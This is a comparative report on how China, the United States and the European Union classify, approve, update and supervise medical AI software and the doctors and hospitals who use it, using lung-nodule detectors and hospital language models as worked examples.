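# Medical AI regulation in China, the United States and the European Union

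## Who regulates medical AI in China, the United States and the European Union

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps people detect, diagnose, monitor or treat illness, usually by finding patterns in images, signals or patient records. For example, one product marks possible nodules on a lung scan, and another suggests diagnoses to a doctor in a rural clinic. Most governments regulate this software under laws written for physical devices such as scanners and pacemakers, and regulate the doctors and hospitals that use it under separate health-care law. China, the United States and the European Union all regulate medical products separately from medical practice, but they divide the two differently.

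China regulates medical AI mainly through two national bodies. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approves drugs and medical devices, including software. The National Health Commission (NHC), the ministry that oversees hospitals, doctors and clinical services, governs how clinicians use them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a role similar to the NMPA's, but individual states rather than a federal ministry license doctors. The EU's device law and AI Act apply in every member state, while national governments organise care.

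### When software becomes a medical device

Whether a program is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning what its maker says it is for, and not simply on whether it uses AI. The *医疗器械监督管理条例* (Regulation on the Supervision and Administration of Medical Devices, 2024), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, covers articles used directly or indirectly on the human body, together with the necessary software, for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. It separates devices from drugs by excluding products that work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. The American and European definitions also depend on intended medical use.

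A wristband that counts steps is a consumer product, but it becomes a medical device if the seller markets it for detecting an irregular heartbeat, even if the code stays the same. The China chapter of Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Zhong Lun, draws the line between regulated software and wellness products in the same place, and adds that makers can ask the NMPA to classify a doubtful case. Software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device is called software as a medical device (SaMD).

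Much of the AI used in hospitals does not meet this test. In November 2024, the NHC and two other Chinese agencies listed 84 uses of AI in health care, including hospital management and medical teaching. The NMPA does not approve products for these two uses, but the NHC still oversees the hospitals.

Once software counts as a device, the regulator puts it in a risk class, which determines how much scrutiny it receives. China has three classes. Class I devices carry low risk and need only routine management, Class II devices carry moderate risk, and Class III devices carry higher risk and need special control measures. Chinese officials consider the product's intended purpose, its structure and how people use it. The United States also has classes I to III, while the EU has I, IIa, IIb and III. Each jurisdiction has its own criteria, so a Class II product in one may be in a higher or lower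 class in another.

Regulators approve a product if they judge it safe and effective enough to sell when used as its label describes, but approval doesn't control how clinics use it. A hospital may run software validated on adults over children's scans, or a tired doctor may sign its output without reading it, even though the product is the same one the regulator examined. Careful use also can't fix a badly trained model. Supervising use therefore means examining people and institutions: who operates the software, on which patients, with what training, and who is responsible for the result.

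### China: one regulator for quality, another for conduct

In article 54 of the device Regulation, the State Council made drug regulators responsible for supervising the quality of devices in use, and health authorities responsible for supervising the conduct of the people using them. The NMPA's side of the system therefore continues to supervise a product's quality after it enters a hospital.

Before sale, a domestic maker files a Class I device with its city's drug regulator, registers a Class II device with the province's and registers a Class III device with the NMPA. After sale, the maker must monitor adverse events, re-evaluate the device if defects are found and recall it if necessary. Drug regulators can order a halt to its manufacture, sale and use. They also check how hospitals buy and keep devices. *医疗器械使用质量监督管理办法* (2015) (Measures for Supervising the Quality of Medical Devices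 in Use), a separate rule from the NMPA's predecessor, the China Food and Drug Administration, requires a hospital to ask its supplier for the registration certificate.

The NHC's counterpart is Order No. 8, the *医疗器械临床使用管理办法* (2021), or Measures for the Administration of the Clinical Use of Medical Devices. It covers all types of medical institutions but not clinical trials. Under one article on AI, health authorities are to gradually develop norms for the clinical use of AI devices and encourage hospitals to train staff. The NHC's authority over hospitals also extends well beyond devices. The Fujian Provincial Health Commission's *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划*, the national plan for random inspections of medical institutions in 2026, includes checks on operating licences, staff qualifications, device management, patient data and online care.

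Order No. 8 defines a "use safety event" as an injury to a patient that results from fault in the way an institution or its staff used a device. Local health authorities investigate. If they suspect a product defect, they notify the drug regulator at the same level and can suspend use of the same device model in their area during the investigation. If they conclude that nobody misused the device, they hand the case over to the regulator. This process works well enough for a cracked catheter, but it is arguably harder to apply to AI. A missed tumour may result from the AI model, from a scanner the model was not trained on, or from a radiologist who trusted the model too much, and investigators have to separate these causes before they know which authority should handle the case.

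The drug regulator and the health authority also divide responsibility for penalising hospitals. If a hospital uses an unregistered Class II or III device, the drug regulator can fine it five to twenty times the value of the goods when that value is at least 10,000 yuan. The health authority handles cases in which a hospital knowingly keeps using a device with an unresolved safety hazard, and in serious cases the hospital can lose its licence to practise. The China chapter of Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), by the law firm Fangda, reports that authorities have punished the use of unregistered AI software, but that the firm found no publicly reported recall or warning specific to healthcare AI.

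Alongside these two, the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates data and online AI services, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles technology and industrial policy, and the National Healthcare Security Administration sets prices and insurance reimbursement.

### The United States: a federal product regulator and fifty licensing systems

The FDA's power to regulate devices comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and Congress has narrowed that power for software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. This software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes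 the four criteria for exclusion. One is that the maker must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, so AI that reads scans remains a device.

The guidance is nonbinding, according to the CITI Program, a research-training provider. The FDA can also change it easily. The agency issued the current version on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. The next day, it withdrew a separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD), according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Neither action changed the exclusion that Congress had written into the statute.

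The Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software does not regulate clinical practice. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, and a doctor who follows a program carelessly answers to the board whether or not the FDA reviewed the program.

A third body, the federal health IT office (ONC), matters because some decision support falls outside the FDA's oversight. ONC certifies electronic health record software under a voluntary programme. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explained in January that developers who supplied predictive tools as part of certified software had to disclose detailed information about them, known as the AI model card. This requirement applied whether or not the tool was a medical device. ONC's proposed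 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), proposed abolishing the model card requirements along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised requirements with the stated aim of cutting developers' costs.

### The European Union: common product law, national health care

The European Union has no central agency that regulates medical AI. The CE marking is a maker's declaration that a product conforms to EU law, though *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "CE" as Europe's regulatory agency in a table comparing five jurisdictions. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), a notified body must assess all but the lowest-risk software before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate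 for this work. National authorities oversee them and police the market. A certificate from one notified body gives a product access to the whole EU market.

The AI Act of 2024, a general law on AI, adds a second layer of regulation. It treats software as a high-risk AI system if the software is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. High-risk systems carry duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops or markets the system, but some fall on the deployer, a professional user such as a hospital. EU product law therefore also regulates how hospitals use these systems. A hospital must, for example, assign human oversight to competent people. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties.

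Member states control everything else about care. They run or finance their hospitals, decide what insurance pays for and license their doctors. EU law on professional qualifications mainly helps a doctor licensed in one state to work in another. Neither the US federal government nor the EU therefore has an equivalent of the NHC. China's central government directs both the body that approves the software and the body that supervises the hospitals, and it can assign a task to either.

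### Which of these rules bind anyone

The documents described as China's "rules" for medical AI differ considerably in legal standing, though commentary often fails to distinguish them. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest after the constitution, followed by State Council regulations, rules that a ministry issues by numbered order, ministries' normative documents, and then technical guidance and policy plans. The table sorts the main instruments in all three systems.

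| System and body | What it regulates | Main instrument | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: NMPA | Devices, before and after sale | Device Regulation (revised 2024) | Binding State Council regulation |
| China: NMPA | Evidence for AI device applications | Registration review guidelines (2022) | Non-binding guidance |
| China: NHC | Clinical use of devices | Order No. 8 (2021) | Binding ministerial rule |
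| China: NHC | Online care | Internet care measures (2018) | Trial measures, in force |
| China: NHC and four other bodies | Adoption of AI in health care | "AI + healthcare" opinions (2025) | Policy plan |
| US: FDA | Devices | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Federal statute |
| US: FDA | Limits of decision support | Guidance of January 2026 | Non-binding guidance |
| US: state medical boards | Doctors | Licensing laws | State statute |
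| US: ONC | Health record software | Certification rules | Federal regulation, voluntary programme |
| EU: notified bodies, national authorities | Devices | MDR | Directly binding EU regulation |
| EU: notified bodies, national authorities | AI systems | AI Act | Directly binding; high-risk duties postponed |
| EU: member states | Care and professional licences | National health law | National statute |

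Most of the documents that govern medical devices in China rank below regulations and ministerial rules. *深化改革创新,助推医疗器械产业高质量发展*, Yao's news report from a 2025 trade fair, relays an NMPA official's count of one State Council regulation, 14 ministerial rules, more than 140 normative documents, over 2,000 standards and more than 600 technical review guides. Regulations and ministerial rules therefore make up only 15 of roughly 2,750 documents. The system is somewhat more binding than this count implies, because some of the standards are mandatory.

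Guidance can also matter a great deal to a company without binding it. The NMPA's reviewers use the 2022 guidelines to assess AI products, so an applicant who departs from them should have a good reason. Legal summaries tend to blur the distinction between guidance and binding law. Chambers' healthcare AI guide, for instance, lists what developers "must" do "pursuant to" two sets of guiding principles. This is sound practical advice, but it overstates the principles' legal force. The same distinction applies to FDA guidance and to the EU's guidance on medical software.

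The NHC's measures on internet diagnosis and on internet hospitals both have "trial" in their titles, which marks them as provisional. Both have been in force since July 2018, more than eight years. Zhong Lun's lawyers describe the usual Chinese sequence as "policy first, then pilots, then formal regulations", which helps explain why so much of the system has not yet reached formal regulation.

The NHC's *关于促进和规范“人工智能+医疗卫生”应用发展的实施意见* (2025), the implementing opinions on "AI + healthcare", is the document most likely to mislead a foreign reader. The general offices of five bodies signed it on 20 October 2025; the NMPA did not sign. The goals for 2030 are AI assistance for diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary care, and general use of AI support for imaging and clinical decisions at hospitals of the second tier and above. A section on supervision calls for graded management and for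 monitoring of AI in use. The opinions contain no penalties, and a hospital that missed the 2030 target would not break a law. Administrative bodies put the opinions into effect. For example, the Xinjiang Health Commission's regional plan, *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, cites them as its basis and sets matching local goals.

LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes a draft practical guide for healthcare from June, under which physicians remain the decision-makers. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, released the draft for comment.

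China has very little primary legislation specific to medical AI. Fangda writes that "China lacks unified healthcare AI legislation". Statutes cover doctors and basic health care, but the highest instrument dedicated to medical devices is the State Council's Regulation. The NMPA published a draft Medical Device Management Law for comment in August 2024. However, the 2026 legislative plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), as revised in April, does not include a device law among its 34 bills for deliberation or its projects in preparation. The plan lists AI among the subjects for research and drafting but gives no date for considering a bill. The State Council's 2026 agenda includes faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

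## How AI products are classified, approved and updated

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan. Most nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers. A radiologist may have to search hundreds of CT images for them in a single patient, and some software helps by drawing a box around each suspected nodule. If the software misses a nodule, the patient's diagnosis may be delayed, and if it marks a harmless shadow, the patient may have unnecessary scans or a biopsy. Makers can sell this software in China, the United States and the European Union, but the three systems classify it differently and require different evidence.

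### China: what the software does and how proven its algorithm is

Under the NMPA's Announcement No. 47 of July 2021, the class of AI software depends on its intended use and the maturity of its algorithm. An algorithm has low maturity if it is not yet on the market, or if nobody has adequately proven its safety and effectiveness. Low-maturity software that supports clinical decisions belongs in Class III, and other low-maturity software belongs in Class II. *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (Xu and Li, 2021) lists the NMPA's examples of decision support, which include identifying a lesion's features, judging its nature, guiding medication and planning treatment. Processing data and taking measurements for reference do not count as decision support.

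Software that finds nodules therefore goes into Class III, while a program that only measured the diameter of a nodule the radiologist had already marked would go into Class II.

The NMPA uses its ordinary device catalogue to classify software with mature algorithms. According to *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024), software that only offers diagnostic suggestions can be Class II under the catalogue, but software that recognises a lesion automatically and gives a clear diagnostic prompt is Class III. A maker of lung nodule detection software would therefore gain little by arguing that its algorithm is mature. China's review guideline for such software, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则*, lists it under a Class III catalogue code and suggests that makers of nodule software without AI follow the same guideline.

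Under China's 2021 rule, AI medical software can be in Class II or Class III. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) found 31 Class II devices among 154. Some papers wrongly describe a stricter rule. For example, *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* (Wang, 2025) says the NMPA puts all AI medical software in Class III. That was roughly right before the 2021 rule, when, according to Zhang and Yan, officials put any AI software in Class III. They found no Class II approvals in 2020 or 2021.

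The claim may have persisted because of how researchers count approvals. Wang cites 59 approvals by 2023. An earlier study gave the same total, but according to Zhang and Yan, it focused mainly on Class III devices approved by the NMPA itself. A count of national approvals alone leaves out the domestic Class II devices that provinces register.

The rule covers only software that works on "medical device data", such as CT images or heart traces. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal paper on Chinese hospitals' use of the DeepSeek language model, explains that a skin photograph taken for diagnosis with an ordinary camera can also count. Patients' complaints, written test conclusions and electronic medical records are not device data. Han and colleagues write that the NMPA does not regulate a program as a device if it uses only information of that kind.

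### What a Chinese applicant has to show

The nodule guideline turns the NMPA's general registration guidance of 2022 into specific demands. Like that guidance, it is non-binding.

The developer should collect scans from eastern, western, southern, northern and central China, and must not select cases to make the results look better. It divides the scans into training, tuning and test sets, and proves that no scan appears in more than one. It also plots performance against the amount of training data. If performance is still rising steeply when all the training data is used, the developer probably needed more scans.

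The main measures of detection are recall (the share of real nodules that the software finds) and precision (the share of its marks that are real nodules). The developer reports both with confidence intervals and breaks the results down by nodule size and density, patient age and sex, scanner manufacturer, radiation dose and other factors. The suggested size bands are 4–5, 5–8, 8–10 and 10–30 millimetres. Large nodules are easier to find, so software that misses most small ones could still have an excellent average if the test set is full of large ones. If performance differs between groups, the developer has to explain why and state the limit in the user manual. The manual must also tell doctors to confirm every result, and the original AI output should be kept so that errors can be traced.

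Besides this technical testing, the applicant needs a clinical evaluation. Chinese rules allow a clinical trial, a comparison with a similar product already on the market, or an exemption for products in a published catalogue. Han and colleagues stress that the route does not depend on a product's class alone, because products with new functions, algorithms or uses need a full trial. They estimate that registration takes about 18 months without a trial and 36 months or longer with one.

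The NMPA's Center for Medical Device Evaluation then reviews the file under the 2021 registration measures, and the NMPA decides whether to approve the product. Developers can apply for faster innovation review if their product has a novel mechanism, a Chinese patent and clear clinical value. Zhang and colleagues report that 47 AI products have entered this special channel since 2018 and that it shortened review by 83 days on average.

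### What China approved from 2020 to mid-2025

Zhang and Yan built their count from a commercial database because the NMPA's website cannot filter searches by keyword. They searched each device's description and intended use for terms such as "deep learning" and "algorithm", up to 30 June 2025. They then removed non-AI products and routine renewals, and checked the result against the earlier study.

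Approvals rose from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, with 20 more in the first half of 2025. Lung-nodule software was the most common type, with 14 approvals. CT scans were a data source for 96 of the 154 devices, and no device was meant for patients to use directly. The Class II share grew from 3 of 26 approvals in 2022 to 7 of 20 in the first half of 2025. The two classes reached the market on very different evidence:

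| Clinical evidence | Class III | Class II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 116 | 2 | 118 |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Exemption | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 123 | 31 | 154 |

In China, 36 of these devices used a route other than clinical trials, although Zhang and colleagues list trials as a requirement for Classes II and III. Their description is nearly accurate for Class III, so a company with a new nodule detector should plan for a trial, even though 14 approvals already give it products for comparison.

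The total of 154 is approximate. The search would miss a device whose registration does not mention AI, and the study included approvals for major changes to existing devices, so one product could presumably appear twice. Zhang and colleagues give 126 Class III approvals by December 2024, slightly more than Zhang and Yan found six months later. The two teams probably defined "AI device" differently.

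### The United States: three routes and an exemption

The FDA has three main routes to market. In a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. A successful request creates a new device type, and later applicants can use the device as a predicate. Premarket approval is for Class III devices and requires evidence from the device itself, usually including clinical trials, that it is safe and effective.

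CT nodule detectors normally go through the 510(k) route as Class II devices, but they still need clinical testing. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2020) covers the clinical evidence for computer-assisted detection software in 510(k) submissions. In the usual study, several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy. Such a study can use stored scans, so it's generally cheaper and faster than a trial that enrols new patients.

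Decision support that falls under the 21st Century Cures Act's exclusion needs none of these routes. To qualify, software must pass all four tests:

- The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
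- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

A nodule detector fails the first test, even if its output is well explained. A program that uses the radiologist's written report and the patient's smoking history to recommend when to repeat the scan could pass all four. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third test as excluding software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list. In the January 2026 version, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. This is enforcement discretion, which means the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law and can withdraw the concession.

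The follow-up program would probably not be regulated as a medical device in China either, because it uses no medical device data. It probably would be in the EU, because European law has no similar exemption for software that informs decisions about an individual patient. The EU is the strictest of the three on this product, although China is arguably the strictest on the nodule detector.

Generative AI fits these routes less easily because its output is harder to check. An examiner can compare the box that software draws around a nodule with an expert's marking, but a chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable and unacceptable ways. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that sorts generative products along two dimensions of risk, raises the possibility of a competency assessment and lists 26 questions for public comment. Commenters were split, and the paper is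 not policy. A generative product that meets the definition of a device still has to go through one of the existing routes.

### The European Union: one classification, two sets of duties

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Zhang and colleagues note that these criteria put most AI medical software in higher classes than the previous directive did.

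The nodule detector's class is open to argument. A missed cancer can kill, which points to Class III. But a radiologist also reads the scan, and a nodule usually leads to more tests before anyone operates, so Class IIb is more likely. The maker proposes a class and defends it to its notified body, which audits the company's quality system and examines technical files, including the clinical evaluation. For software below Class III, the evaluation can often rest on existing clinical data and studies of stored scans. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard questionnaire that notified bodies have drawn up for AI devices, which should reduce differences between reviewers.

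The MDR class also determines whether the AI Act's strictest product duties apply, with no separate assessment of medical risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in the Act's first annex, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The MDR is one of the listed laws, and it requires third-party assessment of software in classes IIa, IIb and III. The nodule detector is therefore high-risk whichever of those classes it ends up in.

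The Digital Omnibus postponed the date these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. During the negotiations, industry also asked for devices to be taken out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements so that their AI would be regulated through device law alone. Machinery gained an exemption of this kind, but medical devices remain under both laws.

MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, objects that companies will have to meet two overlapping sets of requirements on matters such as risk management and technical documentation, and that the same scarce notified bodies will check both. This would be hardest for smaller firms. Before the Omnibus, Zhang and colleagues also reported that experts had warned of disproportionate burdens if lawmakers did not harmonise the two laws.

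The argument for keeping both laws is that the MDR alone leaves gaps. It requires a device to be safe and to perform as claimed, but it has no detailed rules on how representative the training data must be, what the system must log or how a user should be able to oversee it. It also puts few duties on hospitals. The AI Act covers all of these, and it allows a maker to combine the two sets of documents and go through one assessment. Keeping both laws does duplicate some work, but joint guidance could reduce much of it, whereas an exemption from the AI Act would leave the gaps in place until lawmakers rewrote device law.

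In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the MDR to relax the classification of some software. The proposal would also move devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements, which the Omnibus did not do. The Parliament and the Council must both agree before any of this becomes law. Until then, Rule 11 and Article 6(1) apply as they stand.

### When the algorithm changes

Suppose a hospital buys scanners from a new manufacturer, and its nodule detector performs worse on their images. The detector's maker retrains the model on scans from the new machines, and detection improves substantially. Whether the maker can release the improved version straight away depends on the country.

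China's 2022 guidance distinguishes changes to the algorithm from retraining on new data. Changes to the algorithm usually count as major. Retraining counts as major if it significantly changes the measured performance, even for the better. The maker must obtain a change registration before releasing a major update, but it can release a minor one under its own quality system and include the details in its next application. The improved nodule detector would therefore have to wait for approval. Wang reports that China has simplified change registration for AI devices whose core algorithm stays the same, which might shorten the wait. If software can keep learning by itself after sale, the maker must keep that function switched off or confine it to research unless the NMPA separately approves it, according to Chambers.

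American makers also need a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The United States adds the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the original product. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. For the nodule detector, it might permit retraining for new scanner brands as long as recall on a fixed test set stays above a stated level. The maker could then release the improved version without a new submission. It would still need one for a change outside the plan, such as a claim that the software can tell cancerous nodules from benign ones. The FDA first proposed the idea in 2019 and issued final guidance in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that this guidance extended the idea from machine learning to all AI-enabled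 devices.

In Europe, the MDR requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of a certified device. The AI Act is more flexible because it does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. This provision does not override the MDR, so the notified body must still approve planned changes that could affect a device's safety or performance.

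The choice between a PCCP and change registration depends partly on which risk a regulator would rather take. With a PCCP, a fix reaches patients quickly, but the FDA has reviewed the maker's method rather than the finished version, and it relies on the maker to run the tests honestly. With change registration, an official reviews the new version before its release, but hospitals keep using a version known to be worse in the meantime.

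### Why approval counts do not measure strictness

The FDA's public list includes far more AI devices than any Chinese count. It had 691 entries in October 2023, 1,016 a year later and about 1,250 by July 2025, when China had approved roughly 154. This gap does not necessarily mean that the NMPA is eight times as strict.

The numbers of AI devices approved in the United States and China don't show which regulator is stricter. The FDA began approving them long before China, which approved its first in 2020. The two counts also use different definitions, and the FDA's includes many new versions of existing products that came through the 510(k) route. Above all, neither count includes the applications that failed or the companies that never applied. A strict regulator can easily approve more products than a lenient one if it receives more applications.

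Comparing device classes across regions is not much more reliable. Zhang and Yan contrast China, where 80% of devices are Class III, with Europe, where a study found about 1%, but that study covered 2015 to 2020, before the MDR took full effect.

The evidence behind each product is a more useful measure, and by that measure China looks more demanding. About 77% of the devices in Zhang and Yan's study had a clinical trial, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 43% of American AI devices lacked clinical validation data. These figures are not directly comparable, because a study of stored scans may count as validation without being a trial. There is even less evidence from after approval. Zhang and Yan found no safety recalls among the Chinese devices, compared with 5.8% in a study of American ones, and they suggest that China's later start and less transparent data may explain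 the difference.

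## How the rules govern doctors and hospitals that use AI

Most of what the NHC requires of doctors who use AI comes from its rules on online care. It wrote the first of these in 2018, before hospitals had language models. Its later documents mostly encourage hospitals to adopt AI.

### The ban on AI prescribing

The NHC's 2018 trial measures on internet diagnosis, which do not mention AI, limit online care mainly to follow-up visits. A doctor can treat a patient online only if a physical hospital has already diagnosed a common or chronic disease, and must stop if the patient's condition changes and the patient needs an examination in person. Each online prescription needs the doctor's electronic signature and a pharmacist's check.

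In February 2022, China's National Health Commission and the national administration for traditional Chinese medicine issued the *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）*, trial rules for supervising online diagnosis. Under article 13, doctors must verify their identity before each consultation, and AI software may not impersonate or replace them. Under article 21, the doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and nobody may use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Hospitals must keep the patient's record for at least 15 years and the text, audio and video of the consultation for at least three, so an inspector could check whether a doctor took part.

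Article 2 limits these rules to online care, so Chambers overstates the ban by presenting it as a general one on healthcare AI. Doctors in physical hospitals have a similar duty under the Physicians Law, which requires them to examine patients personally before treating them but does not mention AI prescriptions.

The ban on AI prescriptions comes from China's national rules of 2022, though it is often mistaken for a newer, local rule. In February 2025 Hunan's medical insurance bureau cited those rules when it repeated the ban in a notice on prescriptions that patients fill at insured pharmacies. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) treated the notice as a new provincial ban.

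The 2022 rules do not define "automatically". A program that sends a prescription to a pharmacy by itself clearly breaks them. It is less clear whether the rules are broken when the software fills in the drug and dose and the doctor clicks "approve" two seconds later. The doctor has signed the prescription but arguably has not written it personally.

### The NHC as promoter

The NHC wants software to do much of the work that leads up to that click. The fourth entry in its November 2024 guide to 84 uses of AI is software that suggests diagnoses, tests and drugs to general practitioners. Other entries cover generating treatment plans for particular diseases, drafting medical records with a language model, checking prescriptions before the patient pays, and hospital parking. Each entry only defines and describes a use, so the entries place no obligations on hospitals.

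The "AI + healthcare" opinions of October 2025 became public on 4 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). Besides the 2030 targets for primary care and larger hospitals, the opinions set goals for 2027. By then, primary-care doctors and specialists should be using AI assistance widely, and developers should have built models and AI agents for particular diseases and specialties.

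Provinces can set earlier targets than the national government. Heilongjiang's July 2026 plan calls for AI diagnosis and treatment systems in every public hospital of the second tier or above by 2027, while the national opinions set a 2030 target for general use in such hospitals. Heilongjiang also plans five provincial demonstration hospitals and at least one in each city.

第一财经's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026), a news brief, reports National Health Commission figures for August 2026. According to these figures, decision support for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in the four largest municipalities, or about a third of China's county-level areas. The figures do not show how many clinics in each county use the software, or how often doctors follow its advice.

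The opinions' section on supervision instructs officials to write assessment standards for AI applications and to test large models. Hospitals have nothing new to comply with until these instructions become rules. In the 2022 rules, the NHC also encourages provinces to use AI as a supervision tool to spot unreasonable online treatment.

The Physicians Law and Order No. 8, the ministerial rule on clinical use of devices, bind hospitals directly. The 2018 measures and 2022 rules rank lower, but health authorities apply them when they license and inspect online care. The 2022 rules set no fines of their own, and their article 35 refers to higher laws and regulations, such as the Physicians Law, for penalties.

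### Two documents from outside the NHC

Two documents from 2026, neither issued by the NHC, deal more directly with how doctors should treat AI output. The first is a draft security guide from TC260, the standards committee. According to LexisNexis, it would require physicians to review and confirm AI diagnoses and treatment plans, considering factors such as the patient's medical history and lifestyle. Hospitals should tell patients how far AI is involved in their care, and patients could refuse it. Comments on the draft closed on 24 June. The guide would be voluntary even in its final form.

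The second is a finished document, the ethical guidelines on AI imaging research that the science ministry published on 27 August. A medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee wrote them. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that under the guidelines, AI output may not serve as a final diagnosis and doctors make the final decision. Research participants can withdraw their consent at any time.

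Although their title refers to research, the guidelines extend to the point where a hospital starts using the product. 刘 (2026), in *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究*, writes that ethics committees should keep checking whether a model's performance drifts after it goes live. According to 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, developers should test whether results hold across machines, hospitals and populations. The guidelines largely do not cover radiologists who only buy and use an approved product.

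### A hospital installs a language model

Suppose a hospital installs a general language model to draft diagnoses for doctors from each patient's complaint and record. A man comes in with chest pain, and the draft diagnosis is a strained muscle. The doctor signs it, but the man has a blood clot in his lung.

Chinese hospitals already use AI to advise doctors and draft medical records. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, a model developed by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital. During consultations, it retrieves patient histories and offers suggestions on complicated cases. The hospital has supplied it to 46 community health centres and more than 30 major hospitals. At West China Hospital in Chengdu, another system drafted more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025. The hospital estimates that this saved over 300,000 hours of paperwork, or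 about 16 minutes a record, though doctors presumably spend some of that time checking the drafts.

In China, the model is probably not a medical device if it uses only the symptoms patients report and written records, because these are not "medical device data". It would probably become a Class III device if the hospital connected it to CT images. Until then, the NMPA has no product to review, and the NHC's supervision of the hospital is the main safeguard.

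American law could reach the same result in a different way. The FDA's device rules do not cover text-based decision support if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A language model can always write out reasons for its answer, but they may not reflect how it reached that answer. The doctor has something to check if a draft cites particular entries in the record and a clinical guideline, but not if it says only "muscle strain."

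In the EU, a company that sells a model for drafting diagnoses is selling a medical device. If a hospital itself assigns that purpose to a general model, it takes on much of the manufacturer's role. The MDR exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house, but the hospital must still meet the basic safety requirements and show that no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients, and it may not pass the device to another legal entity. An EU hospital would therefore have had to go through the ordinary device procedure to share a model as East Hospital has shared Med-Go.

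### Who must check the draft

All three systems expect a doctor to check the AI's diagnosis, but they enforce this differently. In China the hospital must verify the AI's conclusion against current medical standards, and Chambers finds no "safe harbour" for doctors who relied on AI. The hospital can't defend itself by showing that the model is usually right.

In the United States, doctors' duties when using AI come mainly from state licensing and malpractice law. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, although each state board makes its own rules. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and disclose its use to patients.

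Federal transparency rules would not help this doctor much. The model card requirement, which ONC proposed to abolish, never covered a model that a hospital installed separately from its certified record software. A hospital that wants to know how a vendor trained and tested a model should ask for that information in the contract.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah allowed this through a temporary agreement that relaxes state rules only for Doctronic, so the state's general prescribing law did not change. Chinese doctors may treat much the same patients online, but China's 2022 rules forbid software from renewing prescriptions without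 a doctor's approval.

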